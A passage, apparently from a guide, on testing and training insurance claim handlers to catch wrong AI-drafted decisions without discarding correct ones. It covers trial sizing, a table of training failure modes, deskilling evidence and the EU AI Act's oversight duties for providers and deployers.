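The more suspicious handlers save the insurer some time, because a wrong decision wastes much more time than a discarded draft. But the insurer could probably have saved this time by asking handlers to reject drafts more readily. The more discerning handlers save about three times as many hours.

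Assuming the same correlation of 0.2, a trial with 42 people per group would have only slightly more than a 50 percent chance of detecting the rise in under-reliance from 5 to 11 percent. It would need about 72 people per group for an 80 percent chance. The insurer should therefore base the size of the trial on under-reliance as well as over-reliance. Otherwise, it could report a clear fall in approved errors and miss the 57 additional correct drafts that handlers discard.

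With practice, people can get better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), this ability, measured as d′, rose in all four versions of the experiment, including those in which the AI's confidence signals were distorted or inverted. The insurer's handlers may find this harder to learn because, unlike the participants, they have no confidence signal and must find the warning signs in the claim itself.

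### Other ways the sequence can fail

The same test results, with a few additions, can reveal other failures.

| What goes wrong | How it shows in the data | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers apply a lesson too widely | They reject more right drafts on claims that only resemble the problem cases, such as a domestic bill from a clinic with a foreign name | Add such claims to the matched pairs |
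| They relax about everything else | Over-reliance rises on routine claims | Include more routine errors in practice |
| They remember the practice claims but not the pattern | They do well on repeated claims and badly on new ones | Use more varied examples |
| They check without thinking | They open the right documents but still approve wrong drafts | Ask what each document showed |
| They expect the practice error rate | They predict far too many errors and discard many right drafts in their first weeks | Go through the record of ordinary drafts again |
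| They learn to recognise planted errors | They catch planted errors but miss similar real ones that an audit later finds | Plant real errors from past work |
| The benefit fades | Over-reliance is low on the first test but higher on the second | Add a short session between the two |

The insurer should treat results for any single type of claim cautiously. With two wrong routine drafts per handler and 72 handlers in each group, the trial could reliably detect only changes of about 17 percentage points or more in over-reliance in routine claims.

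One reason the benefit might fade is that handlers miss some errors. In Trattner's model, people combine a stated error rate with the results they see, as the Beta learner does. Suppose a handler reads that 60 percent of foreign-currency drafts are right, and she gives this figure the weight of ten cases. Over the next two weeks she handles 20 such claims, and eight of the drafts are wrong. If she notices only four of the errors, she will think that 16 of the 20 drafts were right. Her new estimate is (6 + 16) ÷ 30, or 73 percent, even though the AI's accuracy hasn't changed. Showing her the audited results would correct this.

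The practice might also make handlers better at deciding claims without making them better at judging the AI. The insurer can check this by adding ten claims without drafts to each test. If handlers' accuracy on those claims also rises, practice has improved their general skill, which may explain some of the benefit.

Unaided accuracy could also fall after months of working with the AI. Trattner describes a colonoscopy study in several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the AI didn't necessarily cause the decline. A similar fall at the insurer would be a reason to schedule the regular unaided work that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

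### What the EU AI Act requires

Organisations in the EU may also have to show that their overseers are competent. The AI Act places duties on both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. In this example, the insurer is the deployer.

Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, detect unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

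According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and, in most cases, keep the logs they control for at least six months. They are otherwise largely free to organise oversight as they choose.

Neither article is in force for high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

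- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and some decisions in education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The two articles leave the designer to decide how much competence is enough, how to test it, how long training should last and what rate of over-reliance is acceptable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Official standards may settle some of these questions. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the later dates give the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them, and that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

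Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal. The students in Skitka's flight task knew the aid could be wrong but still followed most of its wrong advice. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a handler who is aware of automation bias could still do the job badly by rejecting nearly every draft.

Another difficulty is that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the insurer, as deployer, decides how many claims a handler must finish in a day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer's duty to provide training and support may cover some of these causes, though Article 26 doesn't mention workload.

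The invented insurer probably wouldn't have to follow either article. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat AI for risk assessment and pricing in health and life insurance as high-risk, but not AI that checks whether a health claim is valid or calculates the payment. This could change because the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026, general principles).

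The insurer would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that has applied since February 2025. After the July amendments, employers don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, also includes human oversight among the expectations in its opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI.

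If the insurer later used the system to decide whom to cover or what to charge, Articles 14 and 26 would apply from December 2027. Its handlers' test records, including the correct drafts they rejected, would then be useful evidence of their competence, although neither article specifies what evidence would be enough.
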